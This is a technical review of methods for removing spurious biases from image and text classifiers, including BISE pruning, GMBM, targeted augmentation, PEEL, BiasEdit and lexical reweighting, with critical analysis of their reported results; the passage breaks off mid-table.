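De Moura Matos and colleagues published Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE) at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The method needs bias labels, or guesses at them, but no unbiased training set. It switches off whole neurons, or whole filters in a convolutional network, which makes the network smaller and faster.

BISE multiplies each neuron's output by a switch, which is 1 if the neuron's trainable score *m* is zero or higher and 0 if it is negative. Each score starts at zero. The switch's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the scores through it directly. BISE therefore uses a *straight-through estimator*, which keeps the switch at 1 or 0 when computing the output but treats it as smooth when computing gradients. BISE trains only the scores and leaves the original weights unchanged. The coloured-digit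 network has 240 scores and 531,210 weights.

The scores are trained to minimise

reweighted classification loss + γ × mutual information between predicted and true bias

The classification loss gives rare groups more weight. The other term is computed from the *bottleneck*, the features that the network passes to its final layer. A small auxiliary classifier is trained to predict the bias from these features. The term is the *mutual information* between its predictions and the true bias, which measures how much information the predictions contain about the bias and is zero if they contain none. BISE adjusts the switches to reduce the mutual information while the auxiliary classifier continues to train. With two biases, there are two auxiliary classifiers.

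De Moura Matos and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the main classifier can't reveal more about the bias than the auxiliary classifier does. They prove this only for an auxiliary classifier that predicts the bias perfectly, and they concede in their supplement that this condition does not always hold. When the penalty succeeds, the auxiliary classifier can no longer predict the bias perfectly, so the proof no longer rules out that the main classifier uses more of the bias than the penalty measures.

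An experiment with digits whose colour was the source of bias tested how much colour information pruning removed. A new classifier, trained on unbiased data to predict the colour from the bottleneck, was 97.6% accurate with the original network and 82.1% with the pruned one. Random guessing among the ten colours would be 10% accurate, so most of the colour information remained after pruning.

The penalty also contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The next table gives the results for coloured digits with a 99% bias. The original network was 88.9% accurate.

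| Loss used to learn the switches | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary loss and penalty | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Reweighted loss | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Reweighted loss and penalty | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting adds 4.1 points, while the penalty adds 0.1 with reweighting and subtracts 0.8 without it. The remaining 3.0 points come from learning switches with the ordinary loss. That gain may come partly from how De Moura Matos and colleagues chose the final subnetwork, since they used accuracy on unbiased validation data whenever they had some. BISE is therefore mainly a way of applying reweighting to switches instead of weights. But the switches must be learned for this purpose. Removing the filters with the smallest weights, a common way to compress a network, never raised accuracy above that of the original.

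BISE may not be quick to train. Under the standard settings, learning the switches takes 100 passes through the data, as many as training the original network on Multi-Color MNIST. The sensitivity tests suggest that about ten passes would be enough on the easier coloured-digit task. BISE more clearly reduces computation after training, since the pruned network for that task needs about a fifth less per image.

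### Results with one bias

The table shows accuracy in percent on unbiased test images from two datasets with a single bias.

| Dataset | Images aligned | Original network | Pruned | Pruned and finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Biased MNIST | 99.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 96.3 |
| Biased MNIST | 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Biased MNIST | 99.9% | 10.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 |
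| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 |

On Biased MNIST, the dataset of coloured digits, pruning alone recovers most of the accuracy lost to the colour bias, up to a bias of 99.7%. This is good evidence that those networks had learned the shapes of the digits and that the colour was overriding them. At 99.9%, the original network does no better than guessing, and pruning can recover little. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where objects are harder to recognise than digits, pruning alone already fails at 99%, and its results vary widely between runs. So pruning can fail even with only one bias, if the bias is strong enough and the core feature is hard enough to learn.

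How the final subnetwork is chosen matters more on some datasets than on others. On Biased MNIST at 99%, using the last subnetwork instead of the one that does best on validation data lowers accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.7%. On CivilComments, the same change lowers worst-group accuracy from 80.4% to 67.9%, compared with 59.6% for the original network. Much of the gain over the original network there therefore depends on having good validation data.

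### Results with two biases

On Multi-Color MNIST, BISE had labels for both colours. De Moura Matos and colleagues give the accuracy in each group, in percent:

| Method | Both aligned | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0 | 97.2 | 30.3 | 5.2 | 58.2 |
| BISE | 100.0 | 88.8 | 44.5 | 7.7 | 60.3 |
| BISE and finetuning | 100.0 | 97.5 | 71.1 | 13.7 | 70.6 |
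| Voronoi-cell method | 100.0 | 90.9 | 77.5 | 24.1 | 73.1 |
| FFW, with unbiased training data | 34.6 | 35.2 | 39.9 | 35.9 | 36.4 |

Pruning raises unbiased accuracy by only 2.1 points. Accuracy improves by 14.2 points where only the left colour conflicts but falls by 8.4 where only the right one does, raising the error rate there from 2.8% to 11.2%. This looks like a milder form of the middle row of the three-neuron example. BISE has weakened the stronger shortcut, which had been compensating for the weaker one. Where both colours conflict, the pruned network still misclassifies more than 90% of images.

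De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that when biases interact, the pruned subnetworks are poor at separating their effects, with "retraining emerging as the only viable path to robustness". They add that BISE can't be expected to work if the original network contains no unbiased subnetwork.

FFW gives some idea of what this network contains. Nahon and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to show that unbiased subnetworks exist. It searches for them with unbiased training data, so it is unsuitable as a practical remedy. When De Moura Matos and colleagues gave it biased data instead, it lowered accuracy on Biased MNIST from 88.9% to 80.6%. On Multi-Color MNIST, it found a subnetwork with 35% to 40% accuracy in every group, which resembles the bottom row of the three-neuron example. This subnetwork barely depends on either colour but recognises digits poorly. The frozen weights may not contain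 much more information about shape than this subnetwork uses.

De Moura Matos and colleagues cite BISE's higher unbiased accuracy (60.3%, against 36.4% for FFW) as an advantage. Much of the difference comes from images on which at least one colour indicates the correct answer. When both colours are misleading, FFW is more accurate, at 35.9% against BISE's 7.7%.

The poor result for BISE may not be due only to the second bias, because the two digit experiments also differ in network and weighting. Biased MNIST used a convolutional network, and Multi-Color MNIST a plain one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. If background colour were unrelated to the digit, each digit would have its usual colour only 10% of the time, since there are ten colours. The Biased MNIST weights reproduce this by giving conflicting images 90% of the total weight. The Multi-Color MNIST weights give each of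 the four groups a quarter of the total, so each colour still matches the digit in half of the weighted data.

Weighting the four groups equally makes each colour match the digit half the time, which is still a strong clue when there are ten colours. If the other nine colours are equally common, a digit's usual colour is nine times as likely to appear with that digit as with any other given digit, a log-odds of 2.20. Before weighting, the log-odds were 6.79 for the left colour and 5.14 for the right. BISE therefore learned its switches from a loss that still rewarded both shortcuts. Unbiased accuracy also rewards them on this benchmark, because it counts the four groups equally too. A fairer comparison would use the same network for both datasets and weights that make both colours uninformative.

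### What finetuning adds

Finetuning trains the remaining weights for another 50 passes, using the same reweighted loss on the same biased data. On Multi-Color MNIST, it raises unbiased accuracy from 60.3% to 70.6% and accuracy where both colours conflict from 7.7% to 13.7%. It also restores accuracy where only the right-hand colour conflicts.

Finetuning the original, unpruned network with the same loss for the same number of passes would test whether pruning contributes to the improvement. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes that experiment, so the improvement could come entirely from reweighting, which needs no pruning.

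The results with one bias give some reason to suspect this. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 99% bias, the pruned network is less accurate than the original on average, yet finetuning raises its accuracy to 42.4%. On Biased MNIST with a 99.9% bias, pruning removes 86% of the parameters and leaves accuracy at 15.7%, which finetuning raises to 60.5%. Pruning had not found a good subnetwork in either case, so most of the useful learning must have happened during finetuning. Pruning may still have helped, for example by removing neurons that would have led the network to rely on the shortcut again, but only the missing control could show that.

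Kim and colleagues also trained plain networks on Multi-Color MNIST, and even without debiasing, these did better than the pruned and finetuned one. Standard training reached an unbiased accuracy of 74.2%, and upweighting 77.6%. Where both colours conflict, standard training scored 20.8% and upweighting 37.1%, compared with 13.7% for BISE with finetuning.

These figures don't prove that upweighting is better than pruning and finetuning, because the two sets of experiments have very different baselines. Both used small plain networks, which Kim and colleagues describe as having three layers, on the same version of the benchmark. De Moura Matos and colleagues followed the settings of Li, Hoogs and Xu, with 256 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.001, and got nearly the same baseline. For their own method, Kim and colleagues used 512 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.02. It is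 unclear whether they also tuned standard training on the test set.

None of these differences clearly explains the 16-point gap between the two baselines, which is larger than the 12.4 points that BISE and finetuning add to their own baseline. Ordinary training choices may therefore matter as much on this benchmark as the debiasing method does. Comparing each method with its own baseline doesn't show which method is better either, because a network that starts at 58.2% has more room to improve than one that starts at 74.2%.

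In De Moura Matos and colleagues' table, the Voronoi-cell method (Nahon and colleagues, 2023) does better than BISE with finetuning, with an unbiased accuracy of 73.1% and an accuracy of 24.1% where both colours conflict. EIIL's accuracies in the three groups with a conflict are 97.2%, 70.8% and 10.9%, almost the same as those of BISE with finetuning, although EIIL infers its groups and BISE had labels for both colours.

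### Learning each bias in order to suppress it

A method can train separate networks to recognise the biases and use them to steer the main network, instead of looking for neurons to remove. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* introduces one such method, Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which needs labels for every bias, but only during training.

In GMBM's opening stage, the main network turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector *h*. For each bias *j*, a separate encoder learns to predict that bias and produces its own vector *bⱼ*. GMBM then adds the bias vectors to the main one:

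*h*′ = *h* + Σα*ⱼbⱼ*

The final layer predicts the label from *h*′. The weights α*ⱼ* sum to one and are larger for bias vectors that point in a similar direction to *h*. If the cosine similarities are 0.8 for one bias and 0.2 for another, a softmax gives them weights of 0.65 and 0.35. With two biases, neither weight can fall below 0.12, so GMBM always includes both.

Adding bias vectors during training probably helps remove the biases because the vectors can already predict the label on most training images, so the main network has little to gain from learning the biases itself. MAVias uses the same idea when it adds scores computed from irrelevant tags. During training, BAdd ("bias addition"), from the same group as MAVias, also adds features that represent the biases.

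In GMBM's finetuning stage, the final layer predicts from *h* alone. The frozen encoders still supply bias vectors, and GMBM subtracts from each one the part that is parallel to *h*, leaving a direction *lⱼ*. Training then minimises

classification loss + 0.01 × Σ(gradient of the loss with respect to *h* · *lⱼ*)²

The penalty is high if a small movement of *h* along a bias direction would change the loss a lot.

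The main test of two biases uses FB-CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the digit's colour and the background colour both predict the label. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent.

| Strength of both biases | Standard training | FairKL | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5 | 87.6 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| 95% | 57.9 | 61.6 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| 99% | 25.5 | 42.0 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

None of the four earlier methods in the comparison comes close to BAdd or GMBM. FairKL is the best of the four at 90% and 99%. GMBM improves greatly on standard training, but BAdd already provides most of that improvement. GMBM's lead over BAdd grows from 0.5 points to 5.1 as the biases get stronger. The main results don't include GMBM without its finetuning stage, so they don't show whether the penalty is responsible for that lead.

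On CelebA, models predicted gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the biases. GMBM was 94.5% accurate on images that conflict with the lipstick bias and 92.0% on those that conflict with the make-up bias, compared with 93.0% and 91.0% for BAdd and 89.1% and 84.7% for standard training. The two biases presumably overlap a great deal, so reducing reliance on only one would probably achieve little.

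Another test used everyday scenes from MS-COCO. The task was again to predict gender, with sports and outdoor objects as one bias and kitchen and indoor objects as the other. On images that conflict with the sports bias, GMBM was 83.9% accurate, compared with 77.8% for BAdd and 64.6% for standard training. GMBM's accuracy on images that conflict with the kitchen bias is unclear. One version of the paper gives 83.35% in its table but 82.35% in its text, while the version on the project's website gives 82.35% in both places. BAdd scored 83.05%, so the lower figure would contradict the paper's claim that GMBM beats every other method.

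Accuracy improved for each bias separately, which is encouraging because a method that replaced one bias with the other would have lowered one of these figures. But the accuracy tables don't include results for images on which both biases conflict, or worst-group accuracy, which the paper says rose by up to 8%. They also omit upweighting and GroupDRO, the obvious methods to try when every bias has labels. Upweighting was a strong competitor in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so GMBM's value over simpler methods is still unknown.

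### Does the penalty make the network invariant?

The GMBM paper says its penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all known biases, but offers no proof. Invariance would mean, for example, that changing only an image's background colour never changes the prediction. The penalty is much weaker than that, for several reasons.

The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which is small whenever the network is confident and correct, whatever the reason for its answer. Suppose there are two classes, and moving *h* by the vector *lⱼ* changes the network's score by 3. On a bias-aligned image where the network gives the right label a probability of 99%, the gradient along *lⱼ* is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Squaring this and multiplying by the penalty's weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.000009. On a bias-conflicting image where the right label gets only 5%, the penalty is 0.081. The network depends on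 the bias equally in both cases, but the penalty is almost zero on the aligned images, which make up most of the training set. Even on the conflicting image, it is small next to the classification loss of 3.0.

A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. A network can be insensitive to a slight change in *h* and still change its answer when the whole background changes colour.

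The direction *lⱼ* may also differ from the one in which the main network represents the bias, because *lⱼ* comes from a different network. The label loss also trains the bias encoders in GMBM's first stage, so their vectors may include some of the core feature. Subtracting the part parallel to *h* can also remove the penalty when it is most needed. If the main network has learned only the bias, and *h* points in exactly the same direction as *bⱼ*, then *lⱼ* is zero and so is the penalty.

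The accuracy figures also suggest that GMBM's networks are not invariant. If unbiased accuracy on CelebA is the average of accuracy on aligned and conflicting images, as it usually is, GMBM is about 98.9% accurate on images that align on lipstick and 94.5% on those that conflict. For heavy make-up, it is about 99.0% and 92.0% accurate. Conflicting faces may be harder to classify for other reasons, but the paper concludes from its bias-amplification measure that gender remains partly entangled with make-up.

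## Editing or removing training data

GMBM's penalty discourages a network from using a bias, but the bias still helps to predict the label in the training data. Changing the data removes that correlation. A *label-preserving edit* alters a bias attribute in a training image but keeps the core feature and the label. In UrbanCars, a program can cut out a sedan, paste it onto a random background and keep the label "urban". If it does this to every image, the background matches the car only half the time and no longer helps to predict the label.

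Editing also adds examples to the rarest groups, which reweighting cannot do. Randomising both the background and the object in UrbanCars would increase the number of cars whose background and object both conflict with their class from about 20 to about 2,000, out of 8,000.

To remove both biases, a program has to randomise the background and the object in the same image. Suppose it randomises only the background in half of the images and only the object in the other half. In each half, 47.5% of the images still align on both biases and 2.5% conflict on both. The odds that an image with an urban background and an urban object is labelled "urban" are therefore still 19 to 1, a log-odds of 2.94, which is half of the original 5.89. Randomising both in every image reduces the log-odds to zero.

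### Edits that strengthen another bias

*Targeted augmentation* means training on images edited to counter a known bias. Li and colleagues tested it against three biases on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy falls when the test images change and how much accuracy on cartons rises when a watermark is added. Smaller numbers are better.

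| Edits in training | Loss with watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss with new textures | Loss with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each type of edit makes the model rely less on the cue it targets, but the texture and background edits both raise the carton gain from 30 points to 36. Style transfer, which produces the texture edits, changes the surface textures in a photograph but leaves the watermark visible, sometimes more clearly than before.

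Six points is only three of the 50 carton pictures, so this would be weak evidence on its own. A ResNet-50 trained from the start on style-transferred images also had a larger carton gain than the ordinary network, 52 points compared with 40. But its accuracy over all categories fell less when the watermark was added, so its extra reliance on the watermark seems specific to cartons.

On UrbanCars, an existing augmentation method called CF+F removed the 11.2-point object gap and widened the background gap only from 15.3 points to 16.0. It also raised accuracy on images where both biases conflict with the label from 28.4% to 77.4%. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels, reduced the object gap to 4.8 points but widened the background gap to 45.0. It also lowered accuracy on the images where both biases conflict to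 10.1%. Engineers often use CutMix only to improve ordinary accuracy, so a routine training choice can change which shortcut a network depends on.

### One output layer for each type of edit

Li and colleagues suspected that a single output layer cannot adapt to several incompatible edits at once. Their *Last Layer Ensemble* trains one output layer on unedited images and a separate one for each type of edit, all on top of shared features. Another layer learns to predict which edit an image has undergone. For a new image, this prediction sets the weight given to each output layer, so the classification of an image that looks style-transferred depends mostly on the layer trained on such images. Training the edit-predicting layer does not alter the shared features, because otherwise they would learn to represent the biases. The method requires knowing which biases exist and having an edit for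 each, but the training images need no bias labels.

A model trained on UrbanCars with edits that swap backgrounds and objects between classes has an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. Its accuracy is 2.1 points lower when the background conflicts with the class, 2.7 points lower when the object does, and 5.9 points lower, at 90.8%, when both do. Domain-independent training, which used labels for both biases on every training image, reached 89.4% when both conflicted and lost far more in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues again used labelled validation images to decide when to stop training.

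The recogniser is essential. On ImageNet, averaging the output layers without it gave a carton gain of 36 points, which is worse than with no edits. A single output layer trained on all the edits gave 18 points, and the full method gave 10.

But these tests are easy for the recogniser because style transfer produced both the texture edits and the texture test set. Drawings and sculptures are a harder test because no training edit produces them. The loss on them shrinks only from 56.2 points to 54.9, while texture edits alone reduce it to 53.2.

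### Testing edits before training on them

Last Layer Ensemble relies on a correct list of biases. PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which Alavi introduced together with the additive rule, starts from a list of candidate biases and tests which ones affect the network.

PEEL applies each candidate edit to held-out images, and an automatic *validator* rejects results that seem to have changed the object itself. PEEL then measures how far each type of edit moves the network's output on average and compares this with the effect of *null edits* that should be irrelevant, such as flipping the image or slightly changing its colours. Edit types that move the output significantly more than the strongest null edit go on to an audit of 50 accepted images each.

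The audit calculates an upper confidence limit for the share of bad edits, meaning those that changed the core feature, and drops the edit type if the limit exceeds 15%. If none of the 50 edits is bad, the limit is 5.8%. An edit type is kept if at most three of the 50 are bad. PEEL retrains the network with the remaining edits applied to every training image, then repeats the process until no new edit stands out from the null edits.

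On UrbanCars, swapping the background changed the model's output by about 5.0 and swapping the object changed it by about 4.5, compared with at most 1.8 for the null edits. A third candidate, made deliberately invalid to test the audit, swapped the car but kept the old label. The audit rejected it in every run. The second round found nothing new.

The table gives Alavi's worst-group accuracies in percent. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the only bias.

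| Method | Birds with two biases | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| GroupDRO, with bias labels | 85.6 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, with bias labels | 89.6 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.1 | – |
| PEEL, machine-generated edits | 78.9 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

With exact edits, PEEL does better than the methods that use bias labels. In-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars falls only from 98.5% to 97.3%. The 89% that domain-independent training reached was therefore probably due to the training method or the shortage of rare images, rather than a limit on what a network can learn from the cars alone.

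Alavi could make exact edits because the cars, objects and backgrounds were stored as separate layers. The candidate list was also ideal, since it contained the benchmark's two biases and the trap. The 94.1% result therefore shows what perfect edits of the right biases can achieve. An ordinary collection of photographs has neither separate layers nor such a list.

A second version of PEEL finds its own candidates. For each class, it compares the images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. Other models caption both sets and turn the differences into hypotheses, such as that animals appear more often beside urban cars in the first set. When a language model matched these hypotheses to the benchmark's exact edits, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was again 94.1%.

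This search is easy on UrbanCars because the difficult images came from its validation set, where half of the images conflict with any given bias. Among the difficult images, 75% conflicted with the background bias and 80% with the object bias, while none of the confidently classified images conflicted with either. Among the difficult bird photographs, only 10% to 26% conflicted with a given bias, and one run in five missed the watermark until the background was covered.

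### Why generated edits fall short

Few photographs come in layers, so in practice an image-editing model has to make the changes. In a pilot test, Alavi gave such a model the whole image. The model altered the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits, and the validator accepted many of these. Of the accepted edits, 39% to 81% had altered the object, depending on the dataset.

Masking the object reduced that share almost to zero, but many edits did not make the requested change. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in the main test changed the background from one type to the other. In the additive model, flipping the background in 14% of images lowers the salience of a 95% bias from 2.94 to 1.54, so the background remains a useful cue for the network. Adding or removing a watermark almost never worked, and the search with generated edits never kept a watermark hypothesis, so the watermark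 remained fully predictive on the bird photographs.

On UrbanCars, the three complete runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. In the lowest run, the background gap was still 12.1 points, but the object gap had shrunk to 2.8. Some edits targeted animals, but the object gap shrank mostly as a side effect, because every edit meant to remove something repainted the whole background and the object with it.

Editing failed most clearly on CelebA. Gender does not occupy a separate region of the image that an editor can replace, and changing it can easily change the hair too. In the first run, the audit found that 11 of 33 edits based on "feature a man" had changed the hair colour or the person, and dropped them. That left edits to beards and to a sports-stadium background. Retraining with these edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. The beard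 edits may have disturbed the part of the face next to the hair, but Alavi did not test this. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every candidate, so PEEL returned the original biased network.

The low success rates were partly due to the editing model. Alavi used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, so the rates are weak evidence of what current editors could do.

### How many bad edits are tolerable

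An edit that replaces a sedan with a truck but keeps the label "urban" teaches the network to distrust the shape of the car. Alavi works out how many such edits the logistic model can tolerate. Let *p* be the probability that the core feature agrees with the label, and δ the share of training images with a bad edit. After editing, the core feature agrees with the label with probability

*p*(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*)δ

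Let *R* be the summed salience of the uncovered biases. The classifier gets every group right as long as this probability is higher than σ(*R*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*R*)), which converts log-odds back into a probability. Solving for δ gives the tolerance:

δ* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1)

For a core feature that agrees with the label 99% of the time, the tolerance is 50% when no bias is left uncovered, because σ(*R*) is 0.5. With one 95% bias left uncovered, σ(*R*) is 0.95 and the tolerance falls to 0.04 / 0.98, or about 4%. With two, σ(*R*) is 0.997, which is higher than 0.99, so the classifier fails even if every edit is perfect. A validator therefore has to be most accurate in the early rounds, when some biases are still uncovered and it is least likely to be noticed.

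Even fewer bad edits are needed to cause failure when the training data are noise-free. If the biases that the edits don't cover agree with the label in every training image, a single bad edit can make them the only features that do. The widest-margin classifier then ignores the core feature completely. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits, and so would a single genuine image that conflicts with one of the uncovered biases.

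Alavi tested the formula on the bird photographs by pasting in birds of the wrong class. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. The formula had predicted that the model would tolerate 10% bad edits, because the remaining bias, the watermark, agrees with the label 90% of the time.

The rarer class makes up only 21% of these photographs, but the prediction assumed that both classes were equally common. A classifier that has learned this imbalance starts with a log-odds of 1.32 against the rarer class, which acts like another conflicting bias. Adding 1.32 to the watermark's 2.20 lowers the tolerance for bad edits to about 3%. With both biases covered, the tolerance falls from 50% to 21%. Consistent with this, the network started answering with the more common class once 20% of the edits were bad.

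The correction fits these results well, but Alavi derived it after seeing the first prediction fail. On the cats and dogs, where the classes are equally common, worst-group accuracy with all four biases covered declined gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of edits were bad. For a real network, the formula is more useful as a reason to audit edits than as a numerical estimate.

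PEEL's training procedure can make bad edits more harmful. It includes a consistency term, which penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its edited copy. If the edit has replaced a water bird with a land bird, this term trains the network to ignore the difference. With both biases covered and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

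The validator may also share the biases of the network it is meant to help. In another of Alavi's experiments, an adversarial network learned to make edits that would change the classifier's answer and still be accepted by CLIP, the validator. CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. It recognises water birds partly by the water, so it is poorly suited to checking whether the bird is still there. Without extra training, it classified only 73.6% of the birds in its worst group correctly.

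### Editing the label together with the image

*BiasEdit* uses a newer editing model and makes two kinds of edit. Before editing, a vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. From the keywords that are more common in a class than overall, *BiasEdit* then selects the one most informative about that class. In a collection of young and old faces, it selected "woman" for the young and "man" for the old.

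The method then makes two edited copies of each image. One changes the bias attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man who keeps the label "young". The other changes the core feature, turning her into an old woman with the new label "old". Both copies conflict with the bias, and the classifier trains on them along with the originals.

Editing images works even when the original data contain no conflicting images, whereas reweighting needs some. On coloured digits, it raised accuracy on conflicting test images from 0.6% to 91.3%, and on the faces from 38.0% to 62.5%. The class names supply the outside information needed to tell the core feature from the bias. On the faces, editing raised the average of aligned and conflicting accuracy from 68.6% to 80.7%, while generating new images from edited captions lowered it to 62.0%.

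The test with two biases uses CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender and age as the biases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 63.4%, and in-distribution accuracy hardly changed, at 96.5%. The best of the seven other debiasing methods in the comparison reached 53.8%. The comparison does not include Sebra, although the experiment follows Sebra's protocol. Sebra reached 65.3%, but it started from a lower baseline and used a labelled validation set, so it is unclear which method is better.

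The results for two biases include only these two measures. They show that the worst group improved, but not whether the network now relies less on both gender and age or mainly on one of them. More than a third of the faces in the worst group are still misclassified.

The contrast with Alavi's failure on CelebA probably has several causes. Changing someone's apparent gender is less likely to alter their smile than their hair colour, and the editing model was newer. In a separate test, 22 people rated 80 edited pictures of doctors and nurses, giving them 4.1 out of 5 for making the intended change and 4.3 for preserving everything else. These ratings are encouraging, but *BiasEdit* doesn't audit edits before training, so it wouldn't catch a systematic error like the one PEEL's audit found.

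### Removing examples

Discarding the images that teach a shortcut requires no image editing. Subsampling uses bias labels to choose which images to discard. Without those labels, one has to work out which images do the most harm. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) traced the problem to a small number of images in which the bias is simple and the core feature is complex. According to Fazla and Hashemi, Mulchandani and Kim showed that even a few of these images can make a network rely mainly on the bias. An example would be a half-hidden sedan on an unmistakable city street, where the network can get the label right more easily from the street than from the car.

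Fazla and Hashemi's method, from June 2026, separately scores how hard each image's bias and core feature are to use. It first trains a network to specialise in whatever is easy. After each epoch, it gives every image a weight of exp(−loss / median loss), so an image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37 and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. An image's average loss over this training is the score for its bias. A second network then trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its output, much as MAVias adds its tag scores. The image's average loss over this second training is the score for its core feature.

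The method divides the images into two clusters by the first score. It keeps as many images as the budget allows from the cluster where the bias was hard to use, since these are mostly bias-conflicting, and fills any remaining space from the other cluster. With a large budget, it chooses images with the easiest core features, which excludes the harmful kind that Mulchandani and Kim describe. With a small budget, it samples across all levels of difficulty to preserve variety. A new network then trains on the selection in the standard way.

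Using a tenth of the training data, this method raised worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds from 81.2% to 91.9%. On UrbanCars-B, a dataset based on UrbanCars, accuracy for the worst group rose from 66.0% to 84.3%, about the same as the 84.0% from a selection that used bias labels. Neither result shows how well the method handles several biases, because the analysis assumes a single bias attribute and defines the worst group as the worst of the four combinations of label and that attribute. Standard training also does far better on UrbanCars-B than the 20% it reached in Alavi's tests on UrbanCars with both biases.

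On the original UrbanCars, pruning to a tenth of the data could remove both biases if the first score picked out every image that conflicts on at least one. A tenth of the data is 800 images, and about 780 images conflict: 380 on the background only, 380 on the object only and 20 on both. If 20 fully aligned images filled the remaining places, background and object would each match the car in 400 of the 800 images, and no combination of the two would favour either label. Pruning would then keep ten times as many images as subsampling does with labels for both biases.

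If the first network learned only the background, however, the score would pick out the 400 images with unusual backgrounds, and the other 400 would have usual backgrounds. The object would still match the car in about 760 of the 800 images, the same 95% rate as before pruning. Subsampling with background labels alone produces the same training mixture, and it more than tripled the object gap.

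## Language data with thousands of word-label correlations

Most of the image benchmarks above contain between one and four biases, which were added by hand and are easy to name. A sentence has many more possible biases, because any word or pair of words in it may be slightly more common with one label than with the others. Most of these correlations are weak, and they overlap. Giving a training example more weight to correct one word's correlation also changes the balance of every other word in that example.

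The usual test case is *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs. Of the 2,381 training examples that contain the word "nobody", 2,368 have the label "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears is right on 99.5% of these examples without comparing the sentences.

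### Balancing a whole vocabulary

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) examined whether models learn word-label correlations and whether balancing the data removes them. They used three inference datasets (SNLI, MNLI and QNLI) and QQP, a dataset for recognising duplicate questions.

Their test starts with the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the training data. A test example containing one of these words goes into the "usual" set if it has that word's usual label, and into the "unusual" set otherwise. An example with several such words can be in both. A model that ignores the words should be equally accurate on the two sets. A *permutation test* calculates how likely it is that randomly spreading the correct answers across the sets would put at least as many in the usual set as the model got there. A very small probability (p-value)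 is strong evidence of bias.

Inverse-frequency weighting would need a separate group for every combination of words, so Serrano and colleagues computed the weights by optimisation. They looked for a weight *qᵢ* for each example *i* such that, for every word and every label,

total weight of examples with the word and the label / total weight of examples with the word = 1 / number of labels

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. An exact solution may not exist, so the optimisation minimises the squared deviations from these equations over all words that occur at least 100 times. The table shows the average imbalance, which is the distance between a label's share among examples with a given word and its share overall. The last two columns give the same measure for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words.

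| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method failed on MNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with, so Serrano and colleagues continued with the other three. They finetuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, three times on each version of each dataset. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, from scratch, to rule out pretraining as the source of any remaining bias. These are the p-values:

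| Dataset | RoBERTa, original data | RoBERTa, reweighted | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
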